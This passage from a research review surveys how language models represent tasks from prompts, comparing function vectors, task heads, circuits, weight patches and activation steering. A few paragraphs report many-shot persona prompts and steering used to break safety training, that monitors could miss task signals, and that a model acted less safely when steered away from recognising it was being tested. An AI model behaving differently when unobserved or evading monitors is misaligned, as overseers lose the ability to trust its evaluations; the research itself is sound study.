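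Hendel and colleagues used only tasks with one-token answers, and they did not explain how the network builds the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a linear combination of the examples. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), function vectors were effective mostly when the researchers took them from the colons, where an answer is due. Someone monitoring a model at other positions could easily miss them. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the researchers could not get function vectors to work on prompts without examples.

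### Induction heads, examples and instructions

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads, the two candidates for how models learn from examples, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they gave each model a sequence of 50 random tokens followed by a copy of it, and measured how strongly each head attended from a token in the second copy to the token that had followed it in the first. They found function-vector heads with Todd and colleagues' method. The top 2% of heads by each measure had no overlap in seven of the models and 5 to 15% overlap in the other five.

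Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy on tasks set by examples more than disabling induction heads did, and the difference grew with model size. Heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other, so they also tested disabling induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with over a billion parameters, this did about as little harm as disabling heads at random.

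Earlier studies had credited induction heads partly because they used a different measure, for which induction heads do matter: how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads during training, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

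People more often set a task with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city". In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from instructions for about 50 tasks. Since an instruction has no answers to shuffle, they used unrelated text and instructions for other tasks as the uninformative prompts. In the best models, the vectors raised accuracy on bare questions from below 20% to above 50%.

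The two kinds of prompt shared seven of their 20 most influential heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average, so the overlap is more than chance would predict, but most of the heads differ. Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone. This suggests that they hold different information, although for some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well.

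Davidson and colleagues conclude that their method finds no common representation of a task across examples and instructions, but one may still exist. If none does, a monitor built to detect a task from examples might not detect the same task in an instruction, let alone in a disguised request.

### How much does wording matter?

Changing only the format of a prompt can change how well a model does a task, which suggests that prompts for the same task don't all produce the same representation at the same strength. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only formatting, such as separators, spacing and capital letters. Over 53 tasks, with ten random formats for each, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. For LLaMA-2-13B, the gap reached 76 points on one task.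 GPT-3.5, tested on more formats, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the scoring causes much of this sensitivity. Some scoring software compares the probabilities of the permitted answers. Other software looks for an answer in a fixed format, so it can miss a right answer that is worded differently. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the answers were right, the standard deviation was half a point. The objection applies to most of Sclar and colleagues' results, which rely on comparing the probabilities of permitted answers.

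Yet a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, with each question asked under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, some templates led to a right answer and others to a wrong one.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, measured this effect in more than 20 models. They reworded each question several ways and checked that the meaning had stayed the same. For the median model, rewording changed whether the answer was right for 55% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The share was 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 20 to 24% on mathematics and tool use. Language models graded the TruthfulQA answers, and the software that graded mathematics recognised equivalent expressions, so rigid scoring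 probably doesn't explain the results in those two areas. Random variation from sampling doesn't fully explain the effect either. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different.

Average accuracy doesn't show how much a model's success depends on wording. One model might answer half of all questions correctly regardless of wording, while another answers every question correctly in half of its wordings. Both average 50%. If a user tries five wordings and needs all five answers right, the first model succeeds half the time and the second only 3% of the time. If one right answer is enough, the second succeeds 97% of the time. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, Faghih and colleagues found that these two criteria ranked the models in opposite orders in 53% of pairs.

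There may be no prompt wording that is good in general. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models and attributed 54% of the variability on individual questions to the interaction between the wording and the question. A single template was rarely the best or worst for every question. Explaining prompt sensitivity therefore requires describing what happens inside the network on particular prompts.

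### Heads that name the task

Yang and colleagues offer such an explanation. They started from the observation that Llama-3.1-8B could be four times as accurate with one prompt as with another at giving the opposites of the same words. They converted each attention head's output into token probabilities, as if it were the network's final activation. For some heads, the most likely tokens described the task. In the post-trained version of the model, one head in layer 16 produced "cities" after both "The capital city of Japan is" and "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". When the task was to name the company behind a product, the same head produced "companies".

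A head counts as a lexical task head for a given prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens is on a list of words that describe the task. It counts for a prompt style (instructions or examples) if it passes this test on at least 10% of the prompts in that style. Across 17 simple tasks, the two styles shared an average of 73% of these heads, counting only prompts the model answered correctly.

The criterion is loose, so the overlap alone is weak evidence that the heads have the same function in both styles. A transplant experiment gives better evidence. The researchers recorded the heads' average outputs on instruction prompts and on example prompts, scaled them up, and inserted them into a run on the bare prompt "Japan:". Outputs from the two styles raised accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from prompts about Japan's currency did not raise it, even though the two tasks share some heads.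 Depending on the task, the lexical heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance.

This is compatible with the finding that instructions and examples mostly use different heads. Davidson and colleagues chose heads for their effect on the answer, while Yang and colleagues chose them for the words in their output. A model could use one signal to identify the task whether the prompt gives instructions or examples, along with other signals that depend on which it gives. In the tasks where lexical heads account for only 10% of performance, those other signals could account for much of the rest.

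The strength of the shared signal helps explain why some prompts fail. Prompts that led to right answers activated more lexical task heads, and produced larger outputs from them, than prompts that led to wrong answers. Adding examples increased both the number of active heads and the size of their outputs. In 14 of the 17 tasks, at least one of these two measures rose with accuracy.

To test whether weak task signals cause failures, Yang and colleagues took prompts that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the lexical heads' outputs with scaled-up averages from successful prompts. This corrected some of the answers. As they amplified the task signal, more retrieval heads promoted the right answer, and each did so more strongly.

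Other failures come from a competing task. The correct answer to the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:" is Dodge, the maker of the car. But North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country of origin, and the model answered "America". Prompts with this example activated the heads for "maker" less and the heads for "country" more than unambiguous prompts did.

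This is progress on reading a task from the activations. The evidence from the example prompts is more convincing, because a head that yields "cities" after "The capital city of Japan is" may only be repeating the prompt. The missile example also suggests a way to detect a wrong inference. However, the researchers already knew which two tasks to compare and had a list of words for each. To correct a failed prompt, they also had to know which task its writer intended. Successful and failed prompts differ in average strength, but this does not yet provide a rule for predicting whether a new prompt will fail.

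Yang and colleagues suggest that the growing output of these heads could be how a network accumulates evidence in the Bayesian account of prompting. They didn't compare the outputs with a calculated posterior, which Mohammadpour and Franke did in their tiny networks, so the results so far show only that the outputs and the posterior change in the same direction.

The method also depends on tasks having short names. It extended to two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park lies, and the heads accounted for 12 to 50% of performance on these. Amplifying heads that name Python could make the model switch from writing JavaScript to Python. But a request to continue an argument in the manner of a particular friend might have no single word for the method to find.

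### Different circuits for the same task

Two prompts may use the same head in different ways. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied sentences that break off just before a name. For example, if Mary and John have gone to a shop together and the text stops at "John gave the bottle to", the right continuation is "Mary". The researchers' method, ACC++, traces the circuit for a single prompt, meaning the components that lead to the answer and the signals that pass between them. It needs only one run of the model, whereas many earlier methods need repeated runs with altered activations.

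The method explains why a head attends from one position to another. Let x be the activation at the position that receives information and y the activation at the position that supplies it. The head's attention score, before the network converts scores into weights, is

xᵀΩy = Σ σₖ (x · uₖ)(vₖ · y)

The matrix Ω combines the head's query and key weights. The singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, and each pair has a strength σₖ. The score is high when x points along some uₖ and y points along the matching vₖ.

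ACC++ then works in four steps:

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions it connects.
2. Split the receiving activation into the contributions of all earlier components, which is possible because the residual stream is their sum.
3. Measure how far each contribution points along each direction uₖ.
4. Rank these pieces by their estimated effect on the attention weight, and remove them from the top until the weight falls below a threshold.

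The removed pieces are the signals that caused the head to attend where it did. The program does the same for the position that supplies the information, then repeats the process for the heads that sent the signals, working back towards the input.

In GPT-2 Small, the average circuit for these sentences had 85 components and 154 signals, down from 205 and 639 with the previous version of the method. In Gemma-2 2B, the number of signals fell from 7,086 to 215. A language model wrote a short description of each signal, and a test then checked whether the description distinguished texts with a strong signal from random ones. By this standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small were interpretable, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models tested.

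For the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", an ACC++ trace of Gemma-2 2B shows a feed-forward network in layer 17 adding a signal at "is". This signal makes a head in the next layer attend to geographic associations at "Dallas", and that head moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt. The trace can't show what caused the feed-forward network to add the signal, because ACC++ follows only the causes of attention.

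To see how circuits vary, Franco and colleagues used 15 wordings of the sentences about Mary and John, each with the names in either order, and traced only prompts that the model answered correctly. They measured the difference between two circuits as the share of signals the circuits did not have in common. GPT-2's circuits fell into two clear groups, according to whether the person receiving the object was named first or second, and the wording hardly mattered. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many smaller groups that followed the wording.

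One head in GPT-2's layer 9 moves the correct name to the end of the sentence whether that name comes first or second, but it receives very different signals in the two cases. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and the layer 9 head responds to that mark. When the correct name comes first, this can't work, and the circuit relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A list of the important heads would be the same in both cases, so it would not show this difference. The multilingual model mGPT similarly used the same components but partly different signals for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese.

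This is a serious difficulty for an account that has to cover unseen prompts. ACC++ can trace a new prompt only by running the model on it, and by then the model has already computed the first token of the answer. Predicting the circuit from the text alone would require a rule that links features of the prompt to a group of circuits. For sentences of this type, the order of the names might be enough in GPT-2, but in Pythia the rule would have to depend on the wording, and a sixteenth wording might have its own circuit.

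The researchers also formed the groups by sorting circuits they had already traced. A fair test of prediction would require holding back some wordings, predicting which group each belongs to, and only then tracing their circuits. Even if those predictions were right, they would not explain prompt sensitivity, because the model produced the right name for every prompt in these groups. The test would also have to include wordings on which the model fails, and those failures would have to be predicted too.

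## Can a change to weights or activations replace a prompt?

Adding the function vector for capitals can make a model name a country's capital without being shown any examples, so a change inside the network can replace a prompt for some simple tasks. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that for any prompt, and almost any token that comes after it, there is a change to the weights that has exactly the same effect on the network's output as the prompt.

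### A prompt as a change to the weights

Consider a single layer. At the current token x, the attention step produces a vector, which we can call A(C, x) when the context C is present and A(x) when it is absent. The feed-forward network multiplies this vector by its first weight matrix, W, and in the simplest version of the layer everything afterwards depends only on the product. To do without the context, we need a change ΔW that satisfies

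(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(C, x)

Subtracting W A(x) from both sides leaves ΔW A(x) = W (A(C, x) − A(x)). One solution is

ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying this by A(x) cancels the denominator, because A(x)ᵀA(x) equals ‖A(x)‖². The change has rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of the same vector, here A(x). Other matrices also solve the equation, but Dherin and colleagues prove that this one has the smallest sum of squared entries, as long as A(x) isn't zero.

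Suppose W has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the context changes the attention output from (1, 2) to (3, 1). The difference is (2, −1), which W maps to (2, 1). Since ‖A(x)‖² is 5, ΔW has rows (0.4, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.4), and the new matrix has rows (1.4, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.4). The new matrix applied to (1, 2) gives (3, 4), as does the old matrix applied to (3, 1), so in this example changing the weights has the same effect on the layer's output as supplying the context.

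The same edit may do nothing at another token. Suppose the attention output there is (2, −1) without the context and (2, 1) with it. Because (2, −1) is at right angles to (1, 2), the edited matrix still returns (2, 1), whereas the original matrix with the context would return (2, 3). This token needs its own edit, with rows (0, 0) and (0.8, −0.4). In this example the sum of the two edits works for both tokens, but in a two-dimensional layer those two tokens determine the edit completely, so it would work for a third only by coincidence. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so one edit can work for more tokens, but a prompt has to work for far more continuations than that. Dherin and colleagues conclude that in general no single fixed edit can represent a context exactly.

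In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses W through the residual stream, so replacing the context requires adding a vector as well as changing the matrix. With both changes, the researchers removed the context from a ten-layer network trained on linear regression and reproduced its intermediate outputs to within about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the original result to other token positions, later layers and layer normalisation, again with tests on simple regression.

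The theorem explains less about learning from prompts than the paper's title might suggest, because it also holds for networks with random weights and for recurrent networks, which are poor at learning from examples. In experiments, Dherin and colleagues found that as the context grows, each new token changes the implied weights less and less in an attention network, while in a recurrent network the changes never settle. The theorem would hold without this difference. They also show that the sequence of implied changes can be written as gradient descent, the method that trains networks, but they note that any sequence of additions can be written this way. They derive a step of gradient descent on the task itself only for a simplified attention layer with specially chosen weights.

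The formula also doesn't help with a prompt that nobody has run, because ΔW contains A(C, x), which comes from running the model on that prompt.

### Making the change last

If no fixed edit is exact, one can look for the best approximation. Dherin and colleagues computed the exact edits for a set of sample queries, then chose the single matrix closest to all of them. In a one-layer network, this "thought patch" worked better on new queries as the number of sample queries rose towards 100.

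Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, scaled the idea up to Gemma 3 1B, a small post-trained model. They ran the model on each sample with and without the instruction and recorded the difference δᵢ between the two attention outputs at every layer. The best fixed vector is simply the average of these differences. The best fixed matrix M minimises

Σ ‖M aᵢ − W δᵢ‖²

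where aᵢ is the attention output without the instruction. They corrected the layers in order, so that each correction took account of the ones below it.

With ten samples, the patched model added and multiplied lists of numbers perfectly without being told which to do. It translated French words into English with 92.7% accuracy, compared with 97.4% for the original model with the instruction. When rewriting toxic comments, it reduced toxicity about as much as the instruction did, but its versions were less similar to the reference rewrites. For capitals, accuracy was 47.6% with the patch and 79.0% with the instruction, a drop of two-fifths. The paper calls its results on translation and capitals "highly comparable" to prompting, which is fair for translation but not for capitals.

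They also patched in invented dictionaries, which the model can't have learned in training. Recall was perfect with up to four entries and fell to 91% with 32. It dropped much further when the question used a different template from the one in the samples, so the patch had partly stored the form of the question along with the facts.

On the easier tasks, the patch produces the behaviour without the instruction. But the patch is a copy of what the prompt did, so making one requires a prompt that already works.

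### Adding a vector to the activations

The averaged difference is also the usual recipe for activation steering, which Mazzawi and colleagues take as an explanation of why the recipe works. To make a steering vector for some concept, one collects texts that express the concept and texts that don't, runs the model on both, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The vector d is the difference between the two averages:

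d = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

The two sets can be as simple as harmful and harmless requests, or the same question followed by different answers. While the model generates text, a program replaces each activation v at that layer with v + m·d. The number m sets the strength, and a negative m pushes the activation away from the concept. A prompt has no such adjustable number, which is one reason people are interested in steering.

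If examples in the prompt and a vector in the activations can both produce a behaviour, it should be possible to say how much of one is worth how much of the other. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, proposes an exchange rate. It takes up the account in which a model infers a hidden variable from its prompt, and lets that variable have two values, the target concept c and everything else. The odds o are the probability of c divided by the probability of its absence. With N examples in the prompt and a steering strength of m, the equation is

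log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The constant b is the log odds before any intervention, and a is the effect of one unit of steering. The last term is the evidence from the examples, where γ sets its size and α makes each further example count for less. Steering shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the text contains, so in Bayesian terms it changes the prior.

The two halves of the equation rest on different assumptions. The steering term assumes that the network represents the concept as a direction, so that the log odds rise in proportion to how far the activation lies along it. For the examples, Bayes' rule with the paper's likelihood would give evidence proportional to N. The equation departs from the rule by discounting this evidence by α, based on earlier measurements of how slowly models improve with longer contexts.

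Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the target behaviour becomes more likely than not:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With the invented values a = 3, b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, an unsteered model needs 16 examples to reach a 50% probability of the behaviour. Steering with m = 1 reduces this to 4, and m = −1 raises it to 36. With four examples, steering with m = 1 raises the probability from under 5% to 50%. Near the boundary, a small change in the steering or the number of examples can therefore change the behaviour abruptly.

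### How well the equation fits

The main tests used five persona datasets: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each has 1,000 statements, and the model has to answer whether it would say each one. The persona's answer is yes for half of them. Prompts contained up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered as the persona would. Other researchers had used prompts of this kind to get models to abandon their safety training. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested every combination of 25 numbers of examples and 29 steering strengths, and averaged the model's probabilities for each combination over 100 random sets of examples. They then fitted the four constants to the 725 averages for each model and dataset.

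For strengths left out of the fit, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. For the boundary N*, the correlation was 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen. The equation also worked on a task with no persona, in which the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news (0.96). It did less well on concepts that the model already favoured, such as an interest in science (0.87).

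This result is unusually exact for work on prompting, and it clearly supports the claim that the effects of the two controls add up on the log-odds scale. It supports the Bayesian reading less, because any account in which steering and examples contribute separately to a score that is then converted to a probability could lead to an equation of this form. The test of the equation's predictions was also narrow. The researchers left out steering strengths in groups of two or three neighbours, so most predictions filled a gap between measurements of the same behaviour in the same model. The equation can't predict the effect of a new kind of prompt until someone has measured enough prompts of that kind to fit its constants.

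The paper reports further limits. The equation describes averages better than individual cases, so it can't reliably predict the result for a single set of examples. The effects of steering matched the equation only within a range that depended on the dataset, roughly −3 to 3 for the first three personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Beyond that range, the model's answers drifted to chance, even with many examples in the prompt. Steering had no clear effect on Microsoft's phi-4-mini. That model may encode the concepts differently, the vectors may have been poor, or the model may not represent the concepts at all, in which case steering could not change its belief in them. The study tested only one way of making vectors, and only concepts that are either present or absent.

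One of its side experiments fits the theory badly. If examples move the activation towards the concept, a vector computed from prompts with several examples should be at least as good as one computed from a single question. But the researchers found that the vectors from several examples worked less well once all the vectors were scaled to the same length, and they have no explanation for this.

### Prompting against steering

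Yes-or-no answers are a gentle test, because a steered model can give the right one while losing the ability to write a sensible paragraph. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared prompting with steering on open-ended writing. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and asked two Gemma-2 models to respond to ordinary requests while working the concept in. For the prompting method, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept, which went in front of the request. A language model then judged each response from 0 to 2 on three counts: whether the concept was present (c), whether the response addressed the request (r), and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

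score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

The overall score is zero if any of the three component scores is zero, so a response that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the request gets a zero.

Averaged over four combinations of model and layer, prompting scored 0.894, steering with a difference in means scored 0.239, and steering with sparse autoencoders scored 0.165. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Researchers had hoped to use these features as ready-made controls. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, scored 0.543. Wu and colleagues introduced this method, which trains the steering vector by gradient descent on sample responses.

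The methods ranked differently when the benchmark tested whether they could detect a concept in a text. Difference in means was the best detector, slightly ahead of asking a language model. A linear probe was almost as good, but it scored only 0.098 at steering. A direction that lets researchers read a concept from the activations may be nearly useless for producing it, so success on the first of our four tests doesn't guarantee success on the third.

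Part of the gap came from how the comparison was made. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled the scores of autoencoder features by choosing them for their effect on the model's output, whereas *AxBench* had relied on existing descriptions of the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features using tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and set the strength separately for each feature. The features then came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that had averaged 0.615 in *AxBench*. The simpler labels also improved prompting, which stayed ahead. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticizes the list of concepts, which comes from autoencoder features and is therefore often very fine-grained, with no order by subject or level of generality.

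Better training closed more of the gap between steering and prompting. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduced RePS, which trains interventions on preferences between responses. RePS still performed worse than prompting, but when used to suppress a concept in larger models, it resisted hostile prompts that overcame written instructions. HyperSteer uses a second network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept.

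The method that did best began from a closer look at what prompts do. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had a model write a response under an instruction. They then fed it the same response without the instruction and subtracted the activations token by token. The difference is the push that the instruction gave at each token. It was strong at some tokens and nearly absent at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally everywhere. They therefore let the strength depend on the current activation A:

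steered activation = A + α · max(0, A·w + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, α is the overall strength, and w and b determine how strongly to steer at this token. The version called A-PSR applies this steering at every layer and trains all the layers together to reproduce the activations that successful prompting produces.

These are the *AxBench* scores, with the single-layer methods acting at layer 20:

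| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Sparse autoencoder, original features | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Single vector trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

On this benchmark, steering now outperforms prompting. The varying strength accounts for only part of the gain, since a version of A-PSR that steers equally at all tokens scored 0.783 and 1.053, still far above the early methods. A-PSR also has an advantage over the prompt it imitates because its training data excludes the cases in which the instruction failed.

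Heyman and Vandeputte measured how closely their steering method, A-PSR, reproduces the activations a prompt produces, using instructions that make Llama-3.2-3B flatter the user. From layer 10 onwards, A-PSR matched the original instruction's activations more closely than a paraphrase of the instruction did.

Steering couldn't replace the prompt for every instruction. On requests about format, such as a required number of sections, Gemma-2-9B complied 85.7% of the time when prompted and 71.9% under the best form of steering. A vector for "has sections" can't specify how many. For some kinds of instruction, training barely brought the steered activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that a single direction can't express what the prompt does in those cases. Prompting and steering together reached 93.1%, so the vector may be more useful as a supplement to the prompt than as a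 replacement.

### Side effects

A-PSR gets its high scores by expressing the concept more strongly, and on the smaller model its responses became noticeably less relevant to the request. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for more kinds of damage. They ran 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measured fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, and resistance to harmful requests. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall.

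For a sample of 50 concepts on the smaller model, prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered relevance by 0.11. A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48. Difference in means did worse than prompting on both measures, raising the concept score by 0.31 and lowering relevance by 0.27. When the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, most methods expressed the concept about as well as in English, but 11 of the 13 methods, including prompting, lowered relevance more than they did in English. For difference in means, the drop in relevance grew to 0.61.

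The total depends on how one weights each kind of damage, and a steering method beat prompting on some individual measures. The models are also small and date from 2024. Prompting worked much better with nine billion parameters than with two billion, so these results may not hold for current models. Jørgensen and Hansen add that the comparison is uneven because developers train such models to follow instructions but never to work with altered activations. They describe feature steering as *controlled* damage, useful for research but less so in a product.

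Some of the damage has a specific cause, which one can derive from the same picture that led to the belief-dynamics equation. Suppose the log odds of concept j rise with the overlap between the activation and that concept's direction dⱼ. Adding m·dᵢ, the vector for another concept, then changes the log odds of concept j by

m (dᵢ · dⱼ)

The equation for a single concept assumes that this overlap is close to zero. If dᵢ is (2, 0) and dⱼ is (1, 1), each unit of steering adds 4 to the log odds of the intended concept and 2 to the log odds of the other. Such an overlap would explain why steering a story towards sadness also raised its anger ratings.

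Yang, Jiang and colleagues found a sign of such overlap. Weak steering sometimes improved a model on measures unrelated to the target, and steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the improvement. If steering did harm only by disturbing the network, both directions should have made things worse. In practice, someone steering for one concept would have to know the directions of all the others that matter, and nobody has a complete list.

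### Fixing an internal state instead of a text

A prompt can fix only the text that a model observes, so Hubinger and colleagues asked whether fixing the model's internal states instead could select conditionals that no text can.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation almost certainly matches no activation that a prompt can produce. There are only countably many prompts, so they can produce only countably many of the activations in a continuous space. The proof treats the squared distance between a steered activation and a prompt's activation as a function of the network's weights. For common types of network this function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, which means that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. To rule out the first case, the proof needs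 only one setting of the weights for which the distance isn't zero. The argument covers steering vectors made from a difference in means, and even a vector designed to match a prompt's activation at one token would fail to match it at the next.

In three open models, the researchers also searched for prompts that would reproduce steered activations. They tried an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations and also tried adding long runs of examples. Neither method found a match.

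The theorem is about exact equality, though, which is too strict a standard for behaviour. The earlier work it builds on shows that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same activation either, yet a paraphrase can still get the same answer. A better test is how close a steered activation comes to one that some prompt produces. In the searches by Mishra and colleagues, the distances stayed well above zero, although no search can cover more than a small share of the possible prompts. The results of Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that steering can come very close when researchers train it to imitate a prompt. The main practical warning from Mishra and colleagues still holds: breaking a model's safety training by steering it doesn't show that a prompt could do the same.

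In the belief-dynamics equation, steering and examples are interchangeable, since any shift of a·m in the log odds is also worth some number of examples. In the persona experiments, long prompts brought the behaviour close to certainty without any steering. For a concept that text can demonstrate, steering would then be a shortcut to a result that a prompt can also produce.

A prompt's claim that a situation is real is weak evidence, because someone writing a test would include the same claim. Further assurances may not help, and may even look suspicious. A vector that directly shifts the model's estimate of whether the situation is real doesn't have this limit, though the model breaks down if the vector is too strong. Mishra and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude 4.5. The model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests, but unsafe behaviour increased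 when researchers steered it away from recognising that it was in a test, reaching 8% with one vector.

This comes closest so far to conditioning on a fact instead of an observation, but it still falls short. The vector changes what the model takes to be true, but the model is still being tested. Because the concepts overlap, it is also unclear how much of the 8% came from the changed belief and how much from something else the vector changed.

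## Which behaviours can no prompt produce?

Jermyn, one of Hubinger's co-authors on *Conditioning Predictive Models*, has argued that some conditions on a text cannot be imposed by any prompt. A prompt fixes particular tokens, and no choice of tokens is equivalent to the condition that a text never involves violence. Jermyn's other examples were text that people would rate as positive and text that contains a valid chess game. One reader objected that a prompt announcing a chess game and giving its first move would work fairly well. Jermyn gave up the chess example but kept the one about violence. Another reader suggested that prompting and fine-tuning differ only in degree, because soft prompts, which are trained vectors instead of words, can match fine-tuning in large models. Jermyn replied that such vectors fix no tokens and work more like fine-tuning.

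The difference between instructing a model to avoid violence and conditioning exactly on the absence of violence is partly one of degree. If the instruction reduces the chance of a violent sentence to one in a thousand, a story of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of containing no violence, and a better instruction would raise that figure. But exact conditioning also leaves the relative probabilities of all peaceful texts unchanged, which the instruction probably doesn't do, since it is more likely to come before a children's story than before a tax manual.

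### More texts than prompts

Some limits follow from counting. Probabilities sum to one, so a prompt can give at most two texts a probability of one half or more. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ prompts of length n, so these prompts can make at most 2Vⁿ texts that likely. There are V²ⁿ texts of length 2n, so almost all of them have a probability below one half under every prompt of length n. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. The limit matters little in practice, because nearly all the texts it rules out are gibberish.

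They also prove that a prompt much shorter than an answer hardly changes the average log probability of the answer's tokens. Even so, one word asking for French can set the language of a whole book, because after the first page the book's own text is enough to keep the model writing French. A prompt much longer than the answer makes the model give nearly the same answer to all questions that have the same length and end in the same token. The lengths at which these effects appear depend on the model.

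A prompt usually has to work for many inputs, which increases the number of possible behaviours but not the number of prompts. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi consider the case where the prompt, input and answer are each one token long. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 ways to assign answers to inputs but only three prompts. They also construct a transformer in which a single soft vector can select any of the 27 assignments.

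### What a prefix does to attention

An analysis of prefix-tuning, which places trained vectors before the content in every layer, shows a limit that comes from the attention step itself. Any ordinary or soft prompt placed before the content has an equivalent prefix, so the limit applies to those too.

An attention head turns its query-key scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total over all positions. A prefix adds a term to the total but leaves the content tokens' scores as they were. If the prefix receives a share a of the attention, then

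new weight of a content token = (1 − a) × old weight

new output = a × (prefix value) + (1 − a) × old output

Here is a small example with invented numbers.

| Position | Exponentiated score | Weight without prefix | Weight with prefix | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 10 | – | 0.50 | (4, 0) |
| First content token | 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | (1, 0) |
| Second content token | 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | (0, 1) |
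| Third content token | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | (1, 1) |

The output changes a lot, from (0.7, 0.4) to (2.35, 0.2), but the first content token still gets twice as much attention as the second and six times as much as the third. No prefix can make this head attend mainly to the third token, though fine-tuning can, because it can change the weights that produce queries and keys.

This holds within one layer when its inputs are fixed. The shifted outputs feed into the next layer and can change how content tokens attend to each other there. In a simplified two-layer network, Petrov and colleagues show that the prefix adds terms that each depend on a single content position. The prefix can only scale down the term that compares two content positions, while fine-tuning can change the comparison itself.

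Experiments on small transformers tested the theory. A one-layer network trained to sort digits into ascending order did so with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a prefix got 0% on the same task. When a network was trained on four tasks at once, without any indication of which was wanted, a prefix could make it perform any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. With a prefix, a deeper network trained on the same four tasks could combine two of them, sorting a list and adding one to each element, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix got only 1% on a new task, replacing each element with the number of times it occurs in the list. In a four-layer version, fine-tuning with LoRA reached 92% on that task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters got 0%.

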